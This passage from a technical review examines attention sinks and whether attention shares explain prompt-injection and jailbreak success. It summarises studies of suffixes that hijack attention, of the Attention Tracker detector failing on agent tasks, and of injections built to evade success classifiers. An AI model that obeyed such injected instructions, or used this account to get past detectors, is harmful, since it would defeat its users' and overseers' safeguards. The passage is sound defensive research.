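The smaller the permitted error, the closer the start token's weight must come to 100% at every position other than the trigger. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. Ran-Milo also constructs a model that solves the task perfectly with no weight on the start token. This model uses ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't require the weights to sum to one. The task is artificial, but the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B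 does something very similar.

### Could an injected instruction become a sink?

An attacker probably can't make a hidden note on a web page hold attention the way the first token does. The note would have to attract a sink's attention weight through its wording, and that weight would have to carry the note's meaning to later tokens, but the evidence is against both.

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, separated the effect of a token's identity on attention sinks from that of its position. In GPT-2, each token's initial vector is the sum of one vector for the token itself and another for its position. In their tests, the first token received 56.3% of the attention from the second half of each text. When they erased the vector for the token itself, 99.7% of that attention remained. When they replaced the first token's position vector with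 that of the second position, only 3% remained.

Other models form their sinks differently. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, moved the start token to position 8 in a Llama and a Mistral model, and the sink moved with it. The strongest head then gave that position 92% of its attention in Llama and 94% in Mistral. Replacing the start token with an uncommon word almost eliminated the sink in Llama. This result is hard to reconcile with that of Gu and colleagues, who fed LLaMA3-8B random tokens and still found a sink in 91% of its heads. The two teams tested different versions of Llama, which may be why their results differ.

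In both accounts, the weight goes to the first position or to the start token, and the author of a web page normally controls neither. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) suggests that creating a sink deep inside a text is difficult even for someone who controls training. In one experiment, every training text contained a fixed placeholder token at a chosen position. When this position was more than about 16 tokens from the start, the first token became the sink again.

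Gu and colleagues found one case in which the text itself mattered. When a sequence consisted of a single repeated token, the sink disappeared in the Llama and Mistral models. Every position then had the same internal vector, so the attention weight spread across all of them. The input's content can therefore disrupt a sink, but a repeated token doesn't express an instruction.

Ruscio and colleagues tested whether sinks carry meaning by training simple classifiers to identify a text's topic from the model's internal vector at one position. There were four topics, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. At the strongest sinks in Qwen2.5-3B, which received up to 99% of a head's attention, the classifier was right 22% of the time. In Mistral-7B, the positions that gave the highest accuracy, about 40%, received less than 1% of the attention. Part of this result is inevitable because masking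 prevents the first token's vector from containing any information about later text, including a hidden note.

The streaming method that Xiao and colleagues developed keeps a model's predictions stable but doesn't preserve text that has left the cache. With four initial tokens, the sinks, and a window of recent tokens in the cache, several models produced stable predictions over four million tokens. When a Llama-2 model with 2,044 recent tokens in its cache had to answer questions about earlier text, its accuracy was 75% for answers 1,840 tokens back and zero for answers 2,300 tokens back. The sinks were still in the cache, but they held none of the lost content.

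If an attacker managed to turn an instruction's tokens into sinks, the instruction would probably become weaker. It would receive more attention, but if its value vectors shrank as the first token's do, less of its content would reach later tokens. Within one head, the new sink would also reduce attention to all other text by the same proportion, so the balance between a trusted instruction and any other injected one would not change.

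### Sinks in the middle of a text

The argument so far relies on the first token, but some sinks form at other tokens. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, reports that strong delimiters and words with little meaning can also become sinks, and any web page contains many of both.

The most relevant evidence comes from *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). In long reasoning texts, they found sinks as late as position 9,530 in DeepSeek-14B, a model built on Qwen. These tokens behaved normally until layer 22, where the small network that processes each token separately turned their vectors towards the first token's vector, and they began to attract attention. Such secondary sinks lasted 2 to 22 layers and drew less attention than the first token. Wong and colleagues list six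 of 11 model families as having them, all in the Qwen line.

The layers before layer 22 already separate future sinks from other tokens, which weakens the claim that position alone determines which tokens become sinks. The surrounding text may also play a part, and a crafted input might be able to influence that. However, secondary sinks typically form on tokens with little meaning, and their value vectors then shrink like the first token's. Wong and colleagues leave open whether secondary sinks affect the generated text at all. They also studied ordinary mathematical reasoning, not text written to create a sink.

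*AttnTrace* (2025), a method for finding which passages in a context caused an answer, raises a different objection. Attention within a passage tends to concentrate on a few tokens, such as full stops, and the researchers suspect the model uses these tokens to gather information about the whole sentence. Masking allows this because a full stop comes after its sentence and can attend to all of it. The full stop at the end of an injected instruction might then pass the instruction on to later tokens.

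If that is right, some of the tokens that look like sinks are summaries. Su and colleagues define a sink as a token with a large attention weight but a small contribution, so a full stop that carried an instruction would not meet their definition. It would still matter to an attacker, but it would have to compete for attention through the information it carries, like any other informative token. The suspicion in *AttnTrace* is only an interpretation of where the attention weight falls.

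### Whether the first token carries a shared signal

Some researchers reject the idea that sinks are passive. *Contribution Weights* (2026) finds that the sink's value vector points against those of meaningful tokens. When a head spreads small weights over many barely relevant tokens, the sink's contribution partly cancels theirs. The researchers conclude that the sink actively suppresses noise. Their experiments included setting the first token's value vector to zero in layers 2 to 30 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

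In *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) studied models that process video, audio and text together. Nearly every token attends strongly to the sink, so the sink's value vector adds roughly the same bias to every token's output. They regard this bias as a global signal that organises the model's processing.

Their experiments show that sinks can be useful. Removing one head that gave 76% of its attention to the sink raised overall accuracy by 1.4%, but removing another that gave it 78% lowered accuracy by 3.9%. When they suppressed the sink by zeroing one entry of its key, accuracy on a video test fell from 54.1% to 48.6% for Qwen2.5-Omni and from 51.7% to 37.8% for another model.

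The sink's global signal reaches every later token, as an attacker would want. But the model learned this signal in training, and it doesn't depend on what a session contains. The experiments show that a model needs its sink, but not that the sink carries information about the current text. In Qwen models without a start marker, the sink does pass on some information from the input. Ruscio and colleagues could largely predict the main component of two heads' output from the identity of the first token. This information comes from a single token at the start of the session, before any web page.

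The first token can carry more content if someone changes the model's computation. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) lifted the mask for the first token in a single layer, so that the token could attend to the whole prompt and absorb a summary of it. This raised average accuracy on image and text questions by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points over ordinary step-by-step prompting in four models. It also weakened the sink and shifted attention towards the meaningful parts of the prompt. A crafted input can't lift the mask, and a sink that carries content in this way draws less attention.

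Researchers have also linked sinks to backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only someone who controls a model's training can plant.

### Attention without sinks

If attention sinks form because a head's attention weights must sum to one, a model whose heads have another way to output nothing shouldn't need them. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* tested this by adding a gate to each head. The gate multiplies the head's output by numbers between zero and one that depend on the current token, so the head can shut off its output whatever its attention weights are. In the 15-billion-parameter model, this cut the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. The gated model also performed better when the researchers extended its context beyond the training length, scoring 58.8 on a long-context test at 128,000 tokens, compared with 31.7 for the ungated model.

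When all heads shared one gate, the first token still received 30.1% of the attention. Heads are useful at different moments, so a shared gate can't switch off only the idle ones.

Rizwan and colleagues asked whether such designs still prevent sinks at a million tokens, but they trained models with about one million parameters and tested them on at most 768 tokens. The gate lowered the first token's share of attention only from 31.6% to 26.1%, and three training runs of the ungated model ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%, so the comparison is inconclusive. The gates also stayed mostly open, averaging 0.69, compared with 0.12 in the large model where gating worked. The small models probably hadn't trained long enough to learn to close them.

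As the context of the ungated model grew from 96 to 768 tokens, the first token's share of attention fell from 31.6% to 12.6%. Rizwan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the sink was getting worse, because the first token went from about 30 to 97 times an even share. Part of this rise comes from the longer context alone. In a single head with a fixed logit lead, a first token with a 31.6% share at 96 tokens would go from 30 to 42 times an even share at 768. Differences between heads could account for some of the rest, because the first token keeps almost all of its share in a head where its lead is very large.

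The question about a million tokens remains open. Rizwan and colleagues have published a plan to test Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and a million-token window, and set the criteria in advance. They would consider the problem solved if the average share were below 5% at every length, and unsolved if it were above 20% at any length.

Neither outcome would make an injected instruction more prominent than a trusted one. If a sink disappears from a head and the other logits stay the same, the weights on both instructions grow by the same factor. The newer designs make attention shares harder to interpret. A head with a closed gate can put nearly all its attention weight on an instruction and still pass nothing on. In Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers replace softmax attention with a running state of fixed size. These layers have no weights over individual tokens, so attention shares exist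 only in the other 24.

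## From attention weight to influence

The third premise is that a span's attention share determines how much it influences the model's behaviour. Sinks are an obvious exception, so researchers also use three stricter measures. Contribution and the dominance score measure what a span adds to the output of attention, and attention knockout tests whether blocking the span's attention path changes the model's behaviour.

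### Weight times value

What a token adds to a head's output is its weight times its value. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, turned this into a measure. Each head's output passes through one more learned matrix, $W_O$, before it joins the rest of the model. This step is linear, so one can apply it to each token's value separately. The contribution of token $j$ is then

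$$c_j=w_j\,\tilde v_j,\qquad \tilde v_j=v_jW_O$$

and the length of this vector measures how much the token adds.

Kobayashi and colleagues tried the measure on BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT gave very large weights to separator tokens, which mark the end of a passage, and that changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separators had short transformed vectors, and that these vectors were shorter where the weight was larger. The rank correlation between length and weight was −0.69 (−1 would mean exactly opposite orderings, and 0 no relation). The short vectors largely offset the large weights, so the separators contributed little. BERT also gave common words shorter vectors than rare ones, but its attention weights did not follow this pattern.

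In the following example, a single head attends to a sink, a trusted instruction and an injected one. Each counts as one token, and the vectors have only two entries.

| Token | Weight | Transformed value | Contribution | Dominance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.60 | (0.1, 0) | (0.06, 0) | 5% |
| Trusted instruction | 0.15 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.30) | 7% |
| Injected instruction | 0.25 | (4, 0) | (1.00, 0) | 87% |

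The output is the sum of the contributions, (1.06, 0.30). The sink has the largest weight but the smallest contribution. The injected instruction has less than twice the weight of the trusted one but more than three times its contribution.

### The dominance score

Contributions can point in different directions and partly cancel, so their lengths don't add up to the length of the output. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, therefore count only the part of a contribution that points the same way as the total. Let $y$ be everything an attention layer adds to one token, summed over all heads, and let $c_T$ be the sum of the contributions from a span $T$. The span's dominance score is

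$$D_T=\frac{c_T\cdot y}{\|y\|^2}$$

The injected instruction's score is $(1.00\times1.06+0\times0.30)/(1.06^2+0.30^2)=1.06/1.2136$, or 87%. The scores of all spans sum to 100% before rounding. A span whose contribution opposes the total has a negative score, and the others then sum to more than 100%.

The score for one token in one head is the product of the attention weight, the length of the transformed value relative to the output, and the cosine of the angle between those two vectors. The trusted instruction's score of 7% is 0.15 × 1.82 × 0.27. Its transformed value is fairly long but poorly aligned with the output.

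*Contribution Weights* applies the same formula to individual tokens and tests how much each factor matters in Llama-3.1-8B. Attention weight alone explained 5.5% of the variation in the scores, or 45% when the first token was excluded. With that token still excluded, adding length raised the figure to 58%, and adding direction instead raised it to 83%. So attention weight is a mediocre guide to a token's contribution even in ordinary text, and direction accounts for most of the variation it leaves unexplained.

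Those percentages compare one internal quantity with another. The researchers got closer to measuring behaviour by setting the value vectors of selected tokens, excluding sinks, to zero in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Removing the tokens with the highest contribution scores in this way damaged the models' predictions more than removing those with the highest attention weights. Removing the tokens with the lowest contribution scores did less damage than removing those with the lowest attention weights.

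The dominance score can also misstate a span's influence. In the example, the trusted instruction scores only 7% but supplies the entire second entry of the output. If later layers use that entry to choose the language of the reply, an instruction to answer in French would reach them unchanged. A layer's output is also added to the token's existing vector. If the output is small compared with that vector, a span could supply 87% of the output and change very little.

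Influence also passes through dozens of layers, which makes it harder to predict from attention weights. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) tested which attention-based scores predict it best. They replaced single words in a prompt, measured how far the model's preference for the right answer moved, and compared this with each score. The best predictor was the strongest single route from a word to the answer, with rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.68 across nine sets of prompts. The largest attention weight from the answer position to the word came close, with correlations 0.03 to 0.20 lower. Including the lengths of the value vectors didn't help. On questions about Wikipedia passages, it lowered the correlation from 0.68 to 0.57 in one model and from 0.67 to 0.65 in another.

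This seems to conflict with *Contribution Weights*, but the tasks differed. Jin and colleagues used prompts of at most 307 tokens in which the model usually had to copy a single letter or word. Attention weight may indicate influence well when a model looks up a fact but poorly when it weighs many parts of a text.

They also found that popular tools that add up all the routes between a token and the answer favor early tokens, which have far more routes than late ones. In three Qwen3 models, one such tool ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts. It would probably rate a system prompt as more influential than a later web page, whatever either contained.

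### Whether attention explains behaviour

In 2019, researchers were already arguing about whether attention weights show which parts of a text influence a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, with an attention layer on top. One network rated a film review as negative, and its attention weights suggested that the word "waste" was the reason. When they shifted the attention to other words, chiefly "was", the rating stayed the same. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed the sentence with the most attention from the documents a classifier was reading, and its decision stayed the same in more than 84% of cases in every dataset. That sentence still usually mattered more than a random one, so they called attention a noisy predictor of importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter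 (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text instead of taking them from a trained network. When they trained whole networks to attend differently, the new weights differed less from the originals, and in three of four datasets a simpler model performed much worse with the new weights than with the originals. They concluded that attention provides an explanation, though not the only possible one. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side, and *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how such doubts led researchers to move from observing attention to intervening on it.

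*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested instructions directly by telling a model not to use a particular word. In the hard cases, where most failures occurred, the mention of the banned word received 1.1% of the attention when the model disobeyed and 1.2% when it obeyed. "Do not" received 0.6% either way. These are averages over all heads and layers, so they could hide a difference in a few important heads. But they count against the simple version of premise 3, in which the instruction's overall share of attention is enough to tell whether the model obeyed.

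Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed models' attention by raising the logits of articles, prepositions and punctuation. They suspected that these tokens relay context through a sentence. Attention to the tokens rose by 16% to 24% in the models they checked, but GPT-2 and a small Llama model did not improve. In a third model, gains at short distances and losses at longer ones roughly cancelled out. A larger Llama model got worse, though only two runs support that result.

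Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens matter because of the information in their vectors, not because of how much attention they receive. That is plausible, but the test was mild. In one model, the average attention weight rose from 1.13% to 1.31%, and they confirmed the rise only at a distance of five tokens. The test does not show what would happen in the very different case where an injected instruction receives most of a head's attention.

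### Blocking and restoring a path

Attention knockout tests one token's influence on another by blocking the attention between them. Geva, Bastings and colleagues introduced the method in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) to find out how models recall facts. They set the attention logit between the two tokens to minus infinity in every head of the chosen layers, as masking does for later tokens. Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, so this closes the direct path between the two in those layers.

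One of their prompts was "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple". When they stopped the last token from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last token first received information about which fact to retrieve, then received the answer from the subject.

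A knockout also changes the attention on everything else, because softmax redistributes the blocked token's weight among the remaining tokens. In the worked example, blocking the injected instruction raises the sink's weight to 0.80 and the trusted instruction's to 0.20. The output changes from (1.06, 0.30) to (0.08, 0.40). If the model then follows the trusted instruction, part of the reason could be that this instruction's contribution grew by a third.

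Researchers therefore block other paths for comparison. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) tests whether certain heads link a cultural item to its associated identity, and also blocks the path between the item and an unrelated identity. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocks several kinds of path in the same layers. If blocking only one kind changes the answer, general disruption is unlikely to be the cause.

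Patching complements knockouts, which test whether a behaviour depends on a path. Researchers run a model on two inputs and copy some of its internal vectors from one run into the other to test whether what the path carries is enough to produce the behaviour.

These interventions can also reveal influence that attention weights in late layers don't show. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model with a hidden trigger that makes it change language. Attention copied the trigger's information into other tokens' vectors, mostly in the first layer and around layer 17. The later layers passed that information on without needing to attend to the trigger again. Someone who looked only at the last layers' attention could wrongly conclude that the trigger no longer mattered.

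### Crafted inputs that dominate a reply

Ben-Tov and colleagues applied all these measures to jailbreaks, which are crafted inputs that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. These jailbreaks were short machine-optimised strings, mostly gibberish, that followed a harmful request in the user's message. The team ran most of the experiments on Gemma2-2B, with further tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B.

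The researchers first looked for the path through which the crafted input influences the model's reply. A few role tags sit between the user's message and the reply. When the researchers blocked attention from these tags to the crafted input in 1,000 successful attacks, nearly all the attacks failed. Blocking attention from the text of the reply to the crafted input only occasionally stopped an attack.

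The crafted input must do more than supply an agreeable opening, after which the model carries on by itself. When the researchers started the reply with an agreeable phrase and blocked the same path again, more than 60% of the attacks still failed for most of the inputs.

They then used patching on 300 pairs of attacks that made the same request, one successful and one not. Copying the output of attention at the markers from the successful run into the failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed. This is slightly weaker evidence about the crafted input than it appears, because the copied vectors contained contributions from the whole prompt. Together with the knockout, it is still good evidence that the input takes effect mainly through a few tokens just before the reply.

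Ben-Tov and colleagues next averaged dominance scores at the last marker over the upper half of the layers. They compared the machine-optimised inputs with random text, irrelevant facts, formatting requests, forceful but harmless commands and handwritten attacks, each placed after the same 30 harmful requests. The machine-optimised inputs had over 1.5 times the dominance of any other kind. In some layers, they supplied nearly all of the attention output.

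This is the clearest evidence for premise 2, since a string of about 20 tokens accounted for most of the attention output where the reply began. But the handwritten attacks accounted for much less, and injected instructions on real web pages are often readable sentences like these.

In successful attacks, the harmful request itself contributed almost nothing at the last marker, yet the model still answered it. The request's content must have reached the reply by another route, such as the reply's own tokens attending to it. An input can therefore have low dominance at one token and still strongly influence what the model writes.

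Inputs with higher dominance also tended to succeed on more of the 741 harmful requests. Across 350 inputs for Gemma2, the rank correlation between an input's dominance and the fraction of requests on which it succeeded was 0.55. This correlation was measured in one of the later middle layers, where a preliminary test had found the strongest relationship. In Qwen2.5, the correlation reached 0.62 across 100 inputs. Dominance in the first and last layers showed no such relationship.

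A rank correlation of 0.55 leaves most of the variation unexplained, so an input can have high dominance and still fail. Dominance isn't just a side effect of a successful attack, because the relationship also held among attempts that the model refused.

### Damping the largest contributions

If dominance causes these attacks to succeed, reducing it should stop them. Ben-Tov and colleagues took all the contributions from the user's text to the markers, selected the 1% with the largest attention weights, and shrank them to a tenth of their size. The method doesn't require knowing which part of the text is the attack, so they could apply it to harmless prompts as well.

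In the worked example, shrinking the injected instruction's contribution in this way changes the output from (1.06, 0.30) to (0.16, 0.30). The injected instruction's dominance falls from 87% to 14%, and the trusted instruction's rises from 7% to 78%. The trusted instruction's contribution stays the same, because damping happens after softmax and doesn't redistribute the weights.

| Model | Success before | Success after | Largest loss of utility |
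|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60% | 9.3% | 2.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60% | 16.3% | 0.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 23.7% | 1.6 points |

Utility here means scores on a benchmark of everyday requests and on a multiple-choice knowledge test. The researchers built each test set from 60% successful attacks, 20% failures and 20% borderline cases, so the 60% doesn't show how vulnerable the models were. The drop, however, is evidence that a small number of large contributions play a causal role. The researchers chose those contributions by attention weight alone, so raw attention was good enough to find the damaging ones here, even though it is a poor measure of influence in general.

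The attacks in this test were made for undamped models. An attacker who knew about the defence might spread the same influence over many smaller contributions, which Ben-Tov and colleagues did not test.

### One reply is not a session

The experiments tested models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on short prompts, with only one reply per conversation. The crafted input was also in an ideal position, at the end of the user's message and right before the markers it needed to influence.

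Dilution was hardly a factor in such short prompts, and the experiments don't show whether the same inputs could dominate among 100,000 other tokens.

A long session also contains new markers before every reply. To dominate the fortieth reply in the same way as the second, an input from the second turn would have to supply most of the attention output at markers tens of thousands of tokens later, after many other messages. A dominance score for the original input would also miss any influence that the model's earlier replies carry forward.

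## How attention shifts when an injected instruction succeeds

An injected instruction has to compete with a different, trusted instruction, unlike the jailbreaks that Ben-Tov and colleagues studied. If attention share determines which instruction a model follows, attention should move from the trusted instruction to the injected one when an attack succeeds.

### The distraction effect

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, looked for this shift at the last token of the input, from which the model predicts the first word of its reply. When the data contained an injection, some heads in Llama3-8B gave much less attention from that position to the trusted instruction and more to the injected one. The researchers named this the distraction effect and found it only in certain heads, mostly in the first few layers or the middle ones.

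The paper also compared several styles of attack, from a bare instruction added to the data to a combination of tricks. Styles with higher success rates left less total attention on the trusted instruction. This compared styles rather than individual attempts, so it doesn't show that the successful attempts were the ones that shifted attention most.

### How Attention Tracker works

Hung and colleagues turned the effect into a detector, also called Attention Tracker. To find the right heads, they had GPT-4 write 30 harmless sentences, made a second copy of each with a simple override added, and ran both versions through the model under the same trivial instruction. For each head, they recorded the trusted instruction's attention share and computed its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in the two sets. They kept a head only if

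$$\mu_{\text{harmless}}-\mu_{\text{attack}}\;>\;4\,(\sigma_{\text{harmless}}+\sigma_{\text{attack}})$$

Suppose a head's average share of attention on the trusted instruction falls from 0.60 to 0.20 under attack, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04. The head passes because the drop of 0.40 exceeds four times the sum of the standard deviations, which is 0.28. If the standard deviations were twice as large, the drop would have to exceed 0.56 and the head would fail. In Llama3-8B, only 0.3% of the heads passed. Using only these heads gave an AUROC of 0.986 on one test, compared with 0.821 for an average over all heads. By design, the rule can only find heads whose attention to the trusted instruction falls under attack.

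The detector then computes a focus score from the selected heads. In the original paper, this is simply the trusted instruction's average attention share. The published code uses a ratio instead, as Kawasaki and Lee (2026) point out in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, and later studies also use the ratio:

$$\text{focus score}=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}\frac{A_h(\text{instruction})}{A_h(\text{instruction})+A_h(\text{data})}$$

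Here $H$ is the set of selected heads, $A_h$ is the attention share that a span receives in head $h$, and "data" means everything the model was meant to read but not obey. The ratio leaves out the attention sink. If a head gives 0.60 of its attention to the sink, 0.30 to the instruction and 0.10 to the data, its ratio is 0.75. If an injection swaps the last two numbers, the ratio falls to 0.25. A low focus score counts as a sign of attack.

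Hung and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00 on two public collections of test prompts, using five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Attention heads chosen using 30 artificial sentences worked on both collections, so the researchers concluded that the effect carries over to other data and attacks. The AUROCs measure how well the method detected injections, not whether the model obeyed them.

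### Injections that succeed and injections that fail

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, separated successful attacks from failed ones. They tested two open models from 2026, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, with 2,000 attacks each, hidden in material such as support tickets, server logs and code. The attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs all had the same layout, a labelled task followed by labelled outside content. Another language model judged the replies and counted an attack as successful only if the reply followed the injected instruction, rather than just quoting it or warning about it. 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma.

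The researchers tested Attention Tracker, for which they selected 19 attention heads in Qwen and 12 in Gemma, and four signals from the model's internal vectors. PIShield is a classifier trained to recognise injected prompts from the last token's vector. The J-lens translates internal vectors into words the model may be about to use, and the researchers searched these for words connected with attacks. An exposure probe estimates whether an agent has just read an injection, and a role probe estimates whether the model represents untrusted text as a system prompt.

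| Signal | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

On both Qwen and Gemma, Attention Tracker had the highest AUROC of the five methods for separating successful attacks from harmless inputs, but the second lowest for separating failed attacks from the same inputs. The average focus scores, which measure the trusted instruction's share of the attention on instruction and data in selected heads, were accordingly lower when attacks succeeded. Qwen's averaged about 19% for successful attacks and about 53% for failed ones, while Gemma's averaged 23% and 48%.

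PIShield and the J-lens did better on failed attacks than on successful ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model can easily recognise and therefore reject a blatant injection, while a subtler one may be harder to recognise but influence the reply more.

The successful and failed attacks were different texts, so they may have differed in length, wording or source. The researchers had also replaced some failed attacks with rewritten versions that succeeded. The rewriting added another instruction to the untrusted text, and that instruction could have drawn attention by itself. Rewritten attacks made up 41% of the successes on Gemma but only 7% on Qwen. Since the attention gap between successful and failed attacks was just as wide on Qwen, the rewriting probably explains little of it.

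### The same detector on agent tasks

Kawasaki and Lee tested Attention Tracker on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a simulated agent carries out tasks with tools and some tool results contain injections. They used its banking and Slack tasks and the same five models as the original study. On one of that study's prompt collections, the average AUROC was 0.97, in line with the published results. On AgentDojo it was 0.57, barely better than guessing. Gemma 2 9B reached 0.83, but the other four models scored between 0.39 and 0.59.

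The detector did better on another benchmark of tool results, where it averaged 0.72, and on a set of emails, where it averaged 0.89.

Reselecting the heads using AgentDojo examples raised the average on AgentDojo only to 0.62. Kawasaki and Lee trained a classifier that uses the ratio from every head, which reached 0.94. It weights each head by how much its average ratio changes under attack, relative to how much the ratio normally varies. Attention Tracker discards heads that shift attention towards the trusted instruction under attack, but the classifier can use them because its weights can be positive or negative.

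In Qwen2-1.5B, 41.7% of all heads shifted attention towards the trusted instruction when an AgentDojo tool result contained an injection. These heads held 27.1% of the classifier's squared weight, compared with at most 3.6% on the other datasets. The injections therefore changed the model's attention, but not in a consistent direction. A conflicting instruction might return some heads' attention to the original task, but these measurements can't show whether that happened.

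### Why the two results clash

Length is a likely part of the explanation. The focus score compares the instruction with all of the data, so more data can lower it without any attack. Suppose a trusted instruction of 20 tokens has a logit lead of 5 over ordinary text, and an injected instruction has the same length and the same lead. The share formula then gives these focus scores:

| Ordinary data tokens | Harmless | With injection |
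|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 37% | 27% |
| 8,000 | 27% | 21% |

Harmless and attacked prompts are easy to tell apart by score when the data is 50 tokens long, but a harmless tool result of 8,000 tokens gets the same score as an attacked one of 5,000. Kawasaki and Lee found that harmless and attacked AgentDojo prompts, which were much longer than the original ones, had similar scores in Llama3-8B. Hung and colleagues had reported that the score fell only slightly as data grew longer, but they had not tested tool results from agents.

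Length alone can't explain the heads that shifted attention towards the trusted instruction, because extra data should lower the ratio in every head. The structure of tool results may matter, since they are full of field names, dates and account numbers, and a head that reacts to an override in a plain sentence may behave differently among them. The classifier weights that Kawasaki and Lee obtained for Qwen2-1.5B on AgentDojo had a cosine similarity of only 0.06 to 0.17 with those from other datasets, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. Refitting the weights on resampled AgentDojo data gave a similarity of 0.80, so noise isn't the main reason for the difference. Classifiers trained on other data also did poorly on AgentDojo, with average AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.65.

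The AgentDojo test had only 51 samples. If half of them were attacks, a detector that guessed at random would have an AUROC between about 0.34 and 0.66 in 95% of such tests. Four of the five models fall in that range, so the differences between them mean little. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.97 would almost never score that low, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The small sample is a bigger problem for the details. About a quarter of the heads in Qwen2-1.5B did not reliably keep the same direction when the researchers resampled the data, so the 41.7% is approximate. The 0.94 has a confidence interval from 0.84 to 1.00, which does not include the uncertainty from training on so few examples.

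The two studies also used different labels. Kawasaki and Lee's labels marked whether an injection was present, whereas the figures of 0.949 and 0.887 count only injections that succeeded. If most of the AgentDojo injections failed against these small models, the detector mainly faced failed attacks, which it also separated poorly in the other study. This is an inference, since Kawasaki and Lee did not sort their attacks by outcome. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because even the failed attacks in Gupta and Tembey's test gave AUROCs of 0.691 and 0.636, both above 0.57.

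### Detecting an injection and predicting its success

*BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of label on the same attacks. It tested six open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on four tasks, including translation and judging a text's sentiment. Attention Tracker detected the presence of an injection with an AUROC of 1.000 on every model. In one of the sentiment tests, Qwen3-8B resisted 322 of 500 attacks, and the detector flagged all 322.

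An injection can therefore shift attention and still fail. This is hard to reconcile with Gupta and Tembey's low figures for failed attacks, unless the attacks' wording explains the difference. Most of Qin and colleagues' attacks followed six standard patterns, some close to the override used to select the heads, while Gupta and Tembey's attacks were more varied.

Qin and colleagues then trained two classifiers on the ratio of attention on the instruction to attention on the data in every head. The first was trained to detect whether an injection was present. The second was trained only on attacks, to predict whether the model had followed the injected instruction. On that second task, the first classifier's score reached an AUROC of only 0.707. The second classifier reached 0.953, averaged over models and tasks.

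Attention contains good evidence of whether an attack will succeed, but in a different and more scattered set of heads than those that show an injection is present. In Qwen3-8B, the classifier for detecting an injection used about 10 heads per task, while the one for predicting success typically used 100 to 300. In Mistral-Nemo, on a summarising task, the heads for presence were mostly in early layers and those for success mainly in middle and late ones. In one late head of Qwen3-8B, attention stayed mostly on the trusted instruction when the model resisted an attack and often moved away from it when the attack succeeded.

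The success classifier gave positive and negative weights to roughly equal numbers of heads. This suggests that heads move in opposite directions, but less strongly than Kawasaki and Lee's result does, because when many heads carry overlapping information, a classifier can give one a negative weight just to correct for another. Kawasaki and Lee's weights don't have this problem because each depends only on its own head.

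An attack can also succeed without producing the attention pattern that the classifier learned. Qin and colleagues designed 50 injections to evade the success classifier, and Qwen3-8B followed 45 of them. The two classifiers together caught 33 of those 45 (73%), compared with 94% of successful ordinary attacks.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a similar split for jailbreaks. Harmful framing text received equally strong attention whether or not the model complied, yet removing certain attention heads made the model comply less often. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that removing a head doesn't by itself prove that the head had a specific role.

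### Blocking attention to the injected text

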